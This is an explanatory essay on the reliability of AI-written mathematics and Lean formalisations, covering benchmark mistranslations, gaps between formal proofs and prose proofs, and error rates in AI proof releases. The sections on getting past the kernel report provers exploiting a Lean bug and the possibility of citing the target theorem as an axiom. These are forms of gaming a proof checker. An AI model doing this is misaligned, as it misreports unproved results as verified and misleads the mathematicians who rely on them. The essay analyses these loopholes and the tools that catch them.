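To find out how often the translation step goes wrong, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scan Lean statements for common mistakes, and ran them on 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all. The programs flagged 4,833 possible mistakes. Of these, 398 are certain, because the program also produced machine-checkable evidence, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other. Half of the certain mistakes (199) come from axioms added to the files of one benchmark, ProverBench. These axioms assert facts without proving them.

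The 4,833 findings don't show that almost half of the 10,318 problems are faulty, because the 13 versions overlap heavily and a single statement can trigger several of the programs. Seven of the 13 are versions of miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems. Two of those seven contain the same statements, sorted differently into training and test sets, so each of their 74 findings counts twice.

Many findings are only warnings. The most common type, with 1,518 cases, flags a division where the program could not establish that the divisor is never zero. Sometimes that guarantee exists somewhere the program didn't check. The researchers checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 of them real. The programs also miss errors, because they can't detect when a well-formed statement says something different from the prose.

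To test whether language models could find mismatches of that kind, the researchers gave them 92 pairs of prose problems and Lean statements whose errors were already known. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, caught 87 per cent of the errors, but only 30 per cent of the errors it reported were real. That model is about a year old, and a newer one may well do better. A model with this accuracy can help an expert decide where to look, but someone has to go through the false alarms.

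### How a formal statement goes wrong

One of the textbook exercises they examined is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p, and "normal" is a symmetry condition that many subgroups fail.) The Lean version leaves out the word "prime" and requires only a natural number p, so 1 will do. The Sylow subgroup for 1 contains only the identity element and is normal in every group, so a prover can finish in a line or two. The kernel would be right to accept that proof, although the proof has nothing to do with the exercise.

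A missing hypothesis can also make a statement false. CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, includes one about 997 points in the plane. The midpoint of every pair is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version didn't require the points to be distinct, and if all 997 coincide, there is only one red point.

Even the auditors, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, seem to have misjudged a missing hypothesis in their leading example, an exercise from a linear algebra textbook. Given a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, the exercise asks for a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at zero and has the same image under T as V does. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which they call essential. But the result holds in any dimension if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean users normally do, because every subspace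 then has a complement, and any complement of the null space will serve as U. The Lean statement is therefore true, and more general than the exercise.

Subtraction can make a Lean statement differ from the original problem, because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives and 2 − 3 is 0. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark compares two sets. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and M is {2, 5, 10, …}, so M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, and the formula gives 5 each time. N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}, while M still contains 2. N is now a proper subset of M, so the Lean statement is false and can't be proved.

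Lean's library does the same in other cases where an operation has no natural answer. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the real square root of a negative number. This makes proofs easier to write, because a function has a value everywhere, but a translator has to remember to add the conditions left unstated in the prose.

A formal statement can also contain contradictory assumptions, which make every conclusion provable. Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite word written with two letters, whose minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ. To express "minimal", the Lean version said that no natural number smaller than N is a period. But shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word, and no word can satisfy the assumption. A model derived a contradiction from this in a few lines and used it to prove the theorem, without proving anything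 about words. The statement has since been corrected in CombiBench.

Some of these faults lower benchmark scores and others raise them. The researchers picked 20 problems with certain faults, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two, so impossible problems had been lowering the scores. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, many of the faults made problems too easy, and the provers' pass rates fell on a corrected version. The two effects can partly cancel, leaving a plausible-looking score that measures very little.

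Research problems can also be mistranslated into formal statements. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a weaker version of an Erdős problem than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Getting past the kernel

A faulty statement leaves the kernel's guarantee intact. Other tricks avoid the kernel, or widen the set of things a reader has to trust.

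A 2005 Putnam problem concerns an n × n matrix with entries 1 and −1 whose rows are perpendicular to each other. The task is to prove that if the matrix contains a block of 1s with a rows and b columns, then ab ≤ n. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced a Lean proof that reached this inequality in the middle of a calculation and justified it only with the command "apply?".

Lean has a command that searches its library for a lemma that would complete the current step. In versions before 4.20.0, an unsuccessful search could leave a hidden placeholder. If a certain technical error also occurred, Lean dropped the theorem before it reached the kernel and reported no problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but training often rewards provers for each accepted proof, including any accepted because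 of a loophole.

Even if Lean has no bugs, it can accept a proof that doesn't establish its theorem, because anyone can declare a proposition as an axiom and cite it in later proofs. A model can declare the theorem it should prove as an axiom, then finish the proof in one line by citing that axiom. The placeholder "sorry", which marks an unfinished proof, has a similar effect because later proofs can use the unproved statement as though it were a theorem.

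Unproved assumptions are acceptable in a machine-checked proof if the author declares them. In May 2026 ChatGPT found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and the company Logical Intelligence soon formalised the argument. According to Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), the company's file assumed a deep theorem of number theory, whose proof takes more than 100 pages, and derived the counterexample from it. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used a model called Sol to formalise the whole proof from the basic axioms, in 1.2 million lines. Both files compile, so a reader has to check the assumptions to tell which one proves the counterexample in full.

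Some propositions can be settled by calculation. Lean's kernel can do the calculation itself, though slowly. The command "native_decide" instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer through a special axiom. The reader then has to trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel. The compiler is a much larger piece of software, and people have used its bugs to prove "False", from which anything follows.

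Two tools catch most of this. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a finished proof depends on. Comparator, which the Lean community released for judging untrusted proofs, takes one file containing the statement and another containing the claimed proof. It checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. It also excludes native_decide. A proof would fail this test if the model had edited the theorem to make it easier. But Comparator can't detect a mistake in the statement file itself.

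### A correct Lean proof from an incorrect argument

If the formal statement is right, the kernel accepts the proof and the axioms are the standard ones, then the theorem is true. Many papers now come with a machine-checked proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that this doesn't establish that the proof in the paper is also correct, though readers may take it as evidence that it is.

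Their simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They deliberately wrote a bad proof, in which they took −1 as a double root and 1 as a single root, factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and claimed that both factors are non-negative when x ≥ −1. The factorization is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

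When asked to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returned a correct proof based on the right multiplicities, which give p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x ≥ −1, so the theorem holds. The Lean file compiles, but the argument it was supposed to check is still wrong.

The way people use these systems explains the result. The model drafts a formal proof with the prose as a guide, tries to compile it, and revises it until the kernel accepts it. Nothing tests whether the formal proof still follows the prose. If the prose contains an error, the kernel will accept the proof only after the model finds a different argument.

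A model can also change a correct argument when translating it into Lean. In another test, the prose proof showed that the trace of A² is non-negative for a symmetric matrix A by first changing to coordinates in which A is diagonal. The model's Lean proof skipped the change of coordinates and wrote the trace directly as a sum of squares. A mathematician would probably prefer this shorter proof, but it doesn't verify the argument given in the prose.

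### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean files that came with it. Their clearest finding concerns Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which deals with an equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus (a square with opposite edges joined). N measures the rate of change in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹F denotes the solution φ whose average is zero. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest value that G and its derivatives up to order m reach. The paper and the closest Lean theorem then say:

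| Version | Bound on the solution |
|---|---|
| Paper | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Lean | ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ |

C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires controlling one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from the two proofs. Both write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Inverting N means dividing the size of each wave by a number that may be as small as a constant times 1/(1 + |k|), which uses up the benefit of one derivative. With four extra derivatives, three powers of 1 + |k| remain. That is enough, because the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all pairs is finite. The Lean proof relies on a more general lemma that needs a fourth power, so it uses a fifth derivative.

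The second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must coincide. The paper cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operators, which requires taking another derivative. Its bound therefore contains a quantity that the paper's bound doesn't, and neither bound is a weaker form of the other.

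Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be correct, but they expressly make no claim about whether the proof in OpenAI's paper is right. Whether the theorem addresses the Navier–Stokes problem that experts cared about is a separate question. They also expect to find mismatches in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, but have only examined it preliminarily.

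How much this matters depends on what the reader needs. Someone who needs only the final theorem is unaffected, because the weaker bounds were evidently enough to complete the Lean proof. Someone who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives has to check the paper's argument by hand, because the Lean theorem doesn't cover that case. A mathematician who wants to learn from the paper why solutions break down needs the written argument to be correct as well as the theorem.

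According to the paper's abstract, the process "may offer no confidence" in the original argument. That is true in the worst case, as the polynomial shows, but it overstates the problem with the Navier–Stokes files. A formal proof that follows the same plan with a slightly different exponent is fair evidence that the plan works, but poor evidence that any particular line of the original argument is correct.

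Mismatches like these are also becoming easier to find. GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes, after the researchers told it which lemma or bound to examine. Checking its answers took careful work by hand. An author could run the same comparison before publication and list the lemmas whose formal versions differ from those in the paper.

### How much the undecidability result implies

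Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of autoformalisation, and summarise it by saying that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Taken literally, that would make autoformalisation look hopeless, so the exact statement of the theorem matters.

A textbook author might take a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and define n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author might then set r = 1/(n + 1) and state that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. For some polynomials, the equation has a solution for every natural number n, so there is no smallest n without one, and r is undefined.

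A faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the sentence in those cases. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is 9 or more, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether n exists, even with a device that could solve the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). The proof builds on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. More elaborate definitions make the question harder without limit, which is the basis for the phrase "harder than any computational problem".

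This trap exists in Lean. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. But Lean's usual function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n = 0 and r = 1 without an error, and the identity compiles.

The theorem has little bearing on everyday practice. It rules out a translator that answers correctly for every polynomial on the list, but leaves open one that is right about nearly all the mathematics people write and marks the rest as undecided. No known method would let a human referee settle every case either. In ordinary mathematics, an author who defines "the smallest n" is expected to show that there is one.

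Lean can enforce that rule. Its library has a second function for the smallest natural number with a given property, and this one requires a proof that such a number exists. A translation that uses it will not compile until someone supplies the proof. As with subtraction, the problem is default values, so where the prose assumes that something exists, the formal version should require a proof that it does.

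### What formalisation catches

So far the errors have been in the translation. Formalisation also finds errors in the prose, including some that experts miss.

Buzzard wanted a written account of finite flat group schemes, algebraic objects that he needed for his own formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He gave some classic papers to Claude Fable and ChatGPT and had them write an exposition. Just before a workshop in July 2026, he passed it to Logos, a group with a formalisation tool. On the first day of the workshop, Logos told him that one of the claims was false and gave an explicit counterexample. The models had described a standard construction wrongly, and Buzzard had not noticed the error when he read the exposition.

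He was struck that the tool had found a counterexample rather than just getting stuck at the faulty step. A failed formalisation can mean that the argument is wrong, that the library lacks a definition, or that the model isn't good enough, whereas a counterexample shows that the argument is wrong. This is one case, involving an unpublished document, so it doesn't show how often formalisation finds errors. But the reader was a leading expert on the subject and was planning to use the text.

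The same post shows how little a person may have to read. The day after the workshop, a colleague told Buzzard that Sol had answered a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's. In a group with four elements, multiplying four copies of any element together gives the identity. Grothendieck had asked whether the same rule holds for group schemes, and Sol had found one of order 4 for which it fails. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page PDF and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later.

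Buzzard first looked through the 1,076-line file for harmful code, since a Lean file is a program and can delete things from a hard drive. He then took less than five minutes to confirm that the proof compiled and that the theorem stated the existence of a counterexample using only concepts from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. He could check all this without following the proof.

Machine checking saves readers more work when the proof is longer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on 29,511 theorems, and the humans involved wrote none of the mathematics. To see whether Claude proved the right theorem, a reader needs to check only the one-line statement about aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and the definition of the numbers in it.

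Newer research often needs concepts that Mathlib doesn't have, and then the definitions need reviewing too. Mghirbi and Douglas (2026), in *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic*, follow what is now good practice. Their main theorem is that certain infinite groups violate four old conjectures in algebra. One file contains all the definitions and statements but no proofs, and the AI agents that wrote the formal proof were not allowed to change it. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Mghirbi and Douglas also specify which of their results are checked in Lean. For example, they prove in the paper that a random construction produces a suitable group with probability close to 1, but the formal proof shows only that some outcome of the construction works, which is enough for the main theorem.

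Mghirbi and Douglas say readers must still trust that the formal definitions match the paper's intended meaning. They copied several of these definitions, including the one for "word-hyperbolic", from the Comparator challenges that OpenAI had published with its own results. Sharing definitions is sensible because more people look at them and results from different papers fit together. But one bad definition would affect every paper that copied it, without causing any proof to fail.

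### Who checks the statement

Relying on a model to check the statement as well as write the proof can go wrong. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalised a large part of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a system trained on a sample will do on new data. Humans planned the proofs and Claude wrote them, about 30,000 lines in total. Three of the statements Claude was supposed to prove were false, and all three had survived several rounds in which Claude reviewed its own work.

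One of the three relied on the covering number N(ε), the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover a set. It required a bound on N(ε)/N(2ε), the factor by which that number grows when the radius is halved, but assumed only that N(ε) is finite for every ε, which doesn't bound the ratio. Another offered two alternatives, but for some parameter values neither was true. The third used a rectangle to bound the area under a curve from above. A rectangle as tall as the curve's starting point gives such a bound if the curve only falls, but this curve could also rise.

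Each time, Claude kept reporting an unfinished proof and proposed ever larger changes to the structure of the argument. Nobody saw that the statement was false until a human built a counterexample. The kernel never accepted a proof of any of these false statements, but time was lost trying to prove them. These cases don't quite match the danger Zhang and colleagues describe, which is a successful proof of a false statement.

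Meta had a similar problem on a much larger scale. In spring 2026 it announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reactions of Lean users who opened the files. For one book, the project claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, but a reader who looked for an accurate formalisation couldn't find one. Another reader found that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly the results Mathlib already contained. These are comments on individual books, not a systematic audit. Meta's project did include checks that the translations were faithful, most of them done by other AI systems.

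*Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 formalisation projects, maintained by AI agents, that checks proofs and formal statements separately. Automatic checks reject any project that contains an unfinished proof or uses axioms beyond the three standard ones. Language models separately check whether each formal statement matches the project's advertised result. They approved the submission in most reviews, but nobody has independently measured how often those reviews were right.

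Based on their three cases, Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person should review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it, and should test any non-trivial inequality on examples. If a model repeatedly fails to finish a proof, they suggest checking the statement next.

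## Error counts in large releases of AI mathematics

When a company releases hundreds of AI-written proofs, an outsider can calculate the error rate as a share of the problems the model tried, the answers it offered, the answers the company released, or the answers a specialist has read. These counts can differ by a factor of ten or more for a single release.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Google DeepMind published a count of its failures as well as its successes. Between 2 and 9 December 2025 it ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős problems then listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier, which reads a draft proof in ordinary language and judges whether it holds up. The verifier let through 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians graded those. They gave no definite verdict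 on 12 of them, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, divide the other 200 like this:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

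All 137 flawed answers had already passed a check by a model, so more than two thirds of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. The team didn't grade the output for the other 488 problems because it had too few experts, so the table can't show how many good proofs the verifier rejected.

The 50 answers in the middle row address questions other than the ones intended. Most came from ambiguous terms such as "convolution", which has an additive and a Dirichlet version. Nobody had told Aletheia which conventions Bloom's site uses, so some of the blame belongs to the people who wrote the prompts. Other questions were missing a condition, either because it was dropped when they were copied to the website or because the source had omitted it. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that the site had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then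 pointed out that Erdős had misstated his own question. A Lean proof would not have revealed the mistake, since it would have proved the misstated version.

Other conjectures have the same weakness. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures drawn at random from the literature and examines how many of the resulting counterexamples depend on an error or a loose end in the wording. Some answers included a paragraph headed "Scope", which explained that the counterexample refutes the conjecture exactly as stated and listed amendments that would rescue it. One answer offered a graph with a single vertex and labelled it a "literal counterexample", which at least warns the reader that the conjecture was probably meant to exclude that case.

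Only four of the 13 good answers, two complete solutions and two partial ones, seem to be new. In five other cases Aletheia found that someone had already published a solution, and in the remaining four it worked out a proof but people later found an earlier one. The team had at one stage counted nine new results. Each time the count fell, it was because the team or outside experts had found earlier work, not a mathematical error. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089, apparently without its authors noticing that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is a variant of an exercise from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team's experts thought that none of the four new results would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of a student exercise.

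The figure of 13 out of 700, just under 2 per cent, is not a reliable success rate. Jiang and colleagues point out that the 13 includes both proofs and literature searches, and that the 700 counts problems labelled "open" in a database, whether or not anyone has confirmed that they are. "Open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a solution and didn't find one. The figure of 137 out of 200 is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an AI-written proof, because it describes answers that a model had already checked before a person saw them. It describes a system from a year ago, though, and today's would very likely do better.

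The grading was also less precise than the decimal places suggest. Most of the graders weren't experts in the relevant field, and their job was to narrow down the answers quickly. They passed 27 candidates to a small group of specialists. Since 63 answers were finally graded technically correct, at least 36 of those never reached the specialists, and their grade seems to depend on a quick first reading. This probably matters little where the question, as misread, was trivial.

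Disagreement among graders mattered more for problem 1051, the most interesting of the new results. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer, which relied on "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences" at an important step. Four accepted the step as something any specialist could fill in, while the fifth marked the proof incorrect, and they never agreed despite arguing about it. Feng and colleagues avoided the disagreement by publishing a proof from a different run. Whether a step counts as a compressed proof or an unjustified assumption evidently depends partly on the reader, though First Proof's referees almost never split like this.

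Feng and colleagues featured the failures so prominently on Terence Tao's advice. They add that claims about AI speeding up mathematics usually leave out the hours people spend checking wrong answers and searching for earlier solutions. In their own project, finding out whether a solution was already known, and whether it answered the intended question, took longer than checking the mathematics.

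### Ten theorems and eighteen reports

OpenAI's ten results of 1 August 2026 are a much smaller and more carefully chosen set. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, using computation that would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices. People then wrote them up with the model's help, and the model produced a Lean proof for each. OpenAI chose to announce these successes, so the number of errors among them depends on that selection as well as on the model's reliability.

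Sienicki and Sienicki organised a project that gathered 18 reports on the ten chapters of OpenAI's manuscript, and they concluded that no confirmed substantive error in a main result remains. Some reviewers chose to stay anonymous. Sienicki and Sienicki contributed to the reports themselves and acknowledge that they are therefore not independent. They also have a stake in the method, since they are preparing similar volumes on physics, chemistry and biology. Mikołaj Sienicki works at a computing academy in Warsaw. Krzysztof Sienicki gives his affiliation as a chair of "Theoretical Physics of Naturally Intelligent Systems" in a small town nearby, and the project's assessment form was also published under the name Naturally Intelligent Systems.

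The 18 reports did not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers, and few of them amount to a full check. Three of the ten chapters have only one report each. One reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated its central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044, and got the same value, but did not rederive all the estimates that lead up to it. The match is useful evidence because a wrong sign or a lost factor of two would usually change such a constant, but an unjustified limit might leave it unchanged. A reviewer of Chapter 10 asked for the steps of an optimisation that the text calls "direct".

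Chapter 8 is the least settled. It proves an inequality known as Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which limits how large a convex body can be if its centre of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates inside it. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. The other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check independently. Neither found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki record the verification as incomplete rather than averaging the two opinions. A later paper by J. Liu builds on the chapter to work out when the inequality becomes an equality, but it does not check the steps in doubt.

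The record is most trustworthy where it is least flattering, in its account of what each reviewer left unchecked. As a certificate of correctness it is weak. Even if all ten reviews had been complete and independent, no errors in ten results would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 31 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence used for First Proof's scores. The Lean proofs are stronger evidence for the theorems. OpenAI's repository lists no unfinished steps in the formal proofs of the ten main results, so the doubt about Chapter 8 concerns the argument on paper more than the inequality. (Complaints about credit, which Scientific American reports, are a separate matter.)

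### An error that the critics made

The one outright error that reviewers alleged in a main argument was their own. Chapter 6 deals with quantum parallel repetition, in which cooperating players who share entangled particles play n copies of a game at once. The question is how fast their chance of winning every copy falls as n grows. Write Wᵢ for the event that they win copy i, W̄ᵢ for the event that they lose it, and W_D for the event that they win every copy in a set D. One lemma in the chapter uses the condition

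(1 / (n − |D|)) · Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where the sum runs over the copies outside D. In words, if the players have won everything in D, their average chance of *losing* one of the remaining copies is still more than δ.

An early audit by the Sienickis reported that this condition pointed the wrong way. They had worked from text extracted automatically from the PDF, which was missing the bar over Wᵢ. Without the bar, the formula is about the chance of *winning*, and the objection to it was mathematically sensible and could even have supported a counterexample. But OpenAI's manuscript doesn't contain that formula. The Sienickis found the mistake when they looked at the typeset page and withdrew the objection in a revised audit dated 25 August.

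Anyone who pastes a paper into a language model runs the same risk, because the model also receives extracted text. Extraction can lose a bar, a prime or a minus sign, which can reverse the meaning of a theorem. The reviewer may then reason flawlessly from the wrong statement to a false objection. The mistake is hard to recognise from the objection alone, but checking it against the original page takes a minute.

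The record contains only one report on Chapter 6, and it seems to be this corrected one. After the withdrawal, the chapter has no known error, but its only reader on record has already misread it once.

### A second way to the same conclusion

Another proof of the same result is often a better answer to a critic. Chapter 4 of OpenAI's manuscript refutes Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture, and a second refutation came from outside the company within days.

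The conjecture is about recovering a group from an algebra. Every countable group has a *von Neumann algebra*, an infinite-dimensional relative of matrix algebras. Building it discards information, so very different groups can have the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this can't happen if the groups have property (T), a strong form of rigidity, and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. A counterexample would be two groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra but are not isomorphic, meaning that they differ by more than relabelling.

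Zhou (2026) gives such a pair in *ICC Property (T) Groups Without W\*-Superrigidity* and compares it with OpenAI's. Both constructions combine a commutative group D with a second group H that acts on it. In the algebra, a space called the dual of D takes the place of D. The algebra depends on how H moves sets of various sizes in this space, but not on the rule for adding two points of the space. Two versions of the construction that differ only in this rule therefore have the same algebra.

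OpenAI's construction keeps H fixed and changes D. In one version, adding any element of D to itself gives zero. In the other, some elements give zero only when four copies are added together. H has no elements of finite order other than the identity, so any element of order four in the combined group must lie in D. Only the second combined group has such elements, so the two groups aren't isomorphic. Zhou keeps both D and H and changes how H acts on D, so he needs a separate argument to show that his two groups aren't isomorphic.

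Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. A fatal gap in Chapter 4 would leave OpenAI's full theorem unproved, but Connes's conjecture would still be false if Zhou's proof holds. Zhou gives only two groups with the same algebra, while OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family, so, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, Zhou's proof confirms that the conjecture fails without reproducing the stronger result.

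The two proofs are not fully independent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a multi-agent system called Danus found most of Zhou's construction under his guidance, and both refutations use the same principle. A mistake in that principle would invalidate both, but this is unlikely because the principle is a standard fact about Fourier transforms. Zhou checked the argument himself and used Lean to check selected parts.

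A later preprint by Z. Song supports Chapter 7 in a different way, by proving a stronger theorem. The chapter proves that it is hard to find a point of an n-dimensional grid whose distance from a given target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible. In a million dimensions that factor is about 1.035, so the theorem rules out only very accurate approximations. Song raises the factor to nearly n^(1/8), or about 5.6 in a million dimensions. If finding a point within 5.6 times the smallest distance is hard, finding one within 1.035 times must be hard as well. Song's theorem therefore implies OpenAI's, as long as the two use the same definitions and assumptions. In that case, a reader who trusts Song's proof doesn't need to check Chapter 7's.

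### Three withdrawals in 722

Reviewers could give each of the ten August results at least one report, but OpenAI's next release was too large for that. On 6 October 2026 the company put 722 manuscripts online, sorted into 372 families, each devoted to one problem. The accompanying notes warned that the results were at different stages of verification. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes their warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

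OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. Three out of 722 is 0.4 per cent, which would be an extremely low error rate for any research mathematics.

The 0.4 per cent figure is a minimum, because a faulty manuscript is counted only after someone reads the faulty passage, recognises the error and convinces OpenAI. Some of the manuscripts run to nearly 200 pages, and specialists cannot read more than a fraction of them in one day. If they had carefully read a tenth, and a careful reading catches half of all fatal errors, three withdrawals would imply about 60 faulty manuscripts, or 8 per cent. Both fractions are invented for illustration, but neither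 can be greater than one, so realistic values can only raise the estimate above 0.4 per cent.

The three withdrawals also came from a single discovery. Errors in such a release come in clusters because the manuscripts borrow from one another, so one sign error in a widely used lemma could invalidate a dozen papers. The 722 manuscripts therefore carry less information about the model's error rate than 722 unrelated papers would. The rate could look too high if one widely used lemma happened to be wrong, or too low if none did.

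Withdrawal is also an extreme outcome, so counting withdrawals alone misses proofs that were repaired. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 further proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October. They consider such repairs normal for mathematics at this level. Together with the withdrawals, that makes 17, or 2.4 per cent of the manuscripts, after four days.

The share of OpenAI manuscripts with errors is 0.4 per cent if "error" means a collapse of the proof that somebody noticed within a day, and 100 per cent if it means a real mistake that a determined checker can find. The second figure comes from eleven papers and wouldn't carry over to the whole release unless they were a random sample. It does fit what mathematicians know about their own papers, where repairable slips are common and false main theorems are rare. Such slips are acceptable to a reader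 who needs only the main theorem, but not to one who plans to build on a particular lemma, because the slip may be in that lemma.

### The problems that are missing

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the release also allows an estimate of its success rate, which reflects the model's ability more than the manuscripts' reliability. If each of the 372 families counts as a success, the model solved about 9 per cent of the problems. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI presents only 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions, and special cases make up another 27 per cent. The full solutions therefore number about 234, or 6 per cent of the problems tried. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 per cent on a different set of problems.

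The model's reliability depends on how the other 3,600 or so attempts ended, which the low solution rate on famous open problems doesn't show. The model may have reported that it was stuck, or it may have written a confident false proof that OpenAI's checks then caught. If it reported being stuck, its output needs little filtering, but if it wrote false proofs, a mathematician who uses the same model without those checks will receive them too. Aletheia's figures suggest that the possibility of false proofs should be taken seriously. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, too few to show which happened.

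### Manuscripts with and without Lean proofs

According to OpenAI's notes, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results in the October release had Lean proofs. The published numbers don't allow a fair estimate of how much more often the other 58 per cent fail, partly because the 42 per cent is a share of main results, while withdrawals are counted by manuscript. There are about two manuscripts for each problem.

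Withdrawal rates can be estimated roughly for results with and without Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because their arguments had failed, and a result with a complete Lean proof doesn't depend on the manuscript's argument, so all three almost certainly lacked Lean proofs. If manuscripts divide in the same proportion as results, about 420 have no Lean proof, and the three withdrawals are 0.7 per cent of them. Like the 0.4 per cent figure, this is a minimum. The group with Lean proofs would have no withdrawals of this sort, almost by definition. Its errors would take another form, such as a formal statement that doesn't match the paper, and on 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

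A label can also overstate the Lean coverage. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the 372 families, chosen for the fame of their problems. Its first pass labelled 19 of them as having a Lean proof of the headline result, though for two of these the Lean files had been inspected only in part. Five more had Lean code only for companion material. One family includes claimed proofs of both the symmetric and the general case of Mahler's conjecture, about the volumes of convex bodies, but only the symmetric case has a Lean proof. The family with a claimed extension of the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem from whole numbers to fractions has no Lean proof.

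Xie did not compile any of the Lean code, and an AI system did the first reading of each family, so these labels only suggest where to check. The survey also records which results depend on other OpenAI manuscripts that nobody has verified. Given the sign error, this may be the survey's most useful column, because reviewers can help verify the most results per hour by starting with the manuscripts that others rely on.

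Refereeing a random sample would allow a proper estimate of the release's error rate. If specialists chose 60 manuscripts at random from those without Lean proofs, refereed them fully and found no fatal errors, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 6 per cent of that group were fatally flawed. This would take far more work than refereeing First Proof's 39 short solutions did, since some of the manuscripts might be nearly 200 pages long. The model that wrote them may also be obsolete before the referees finish.

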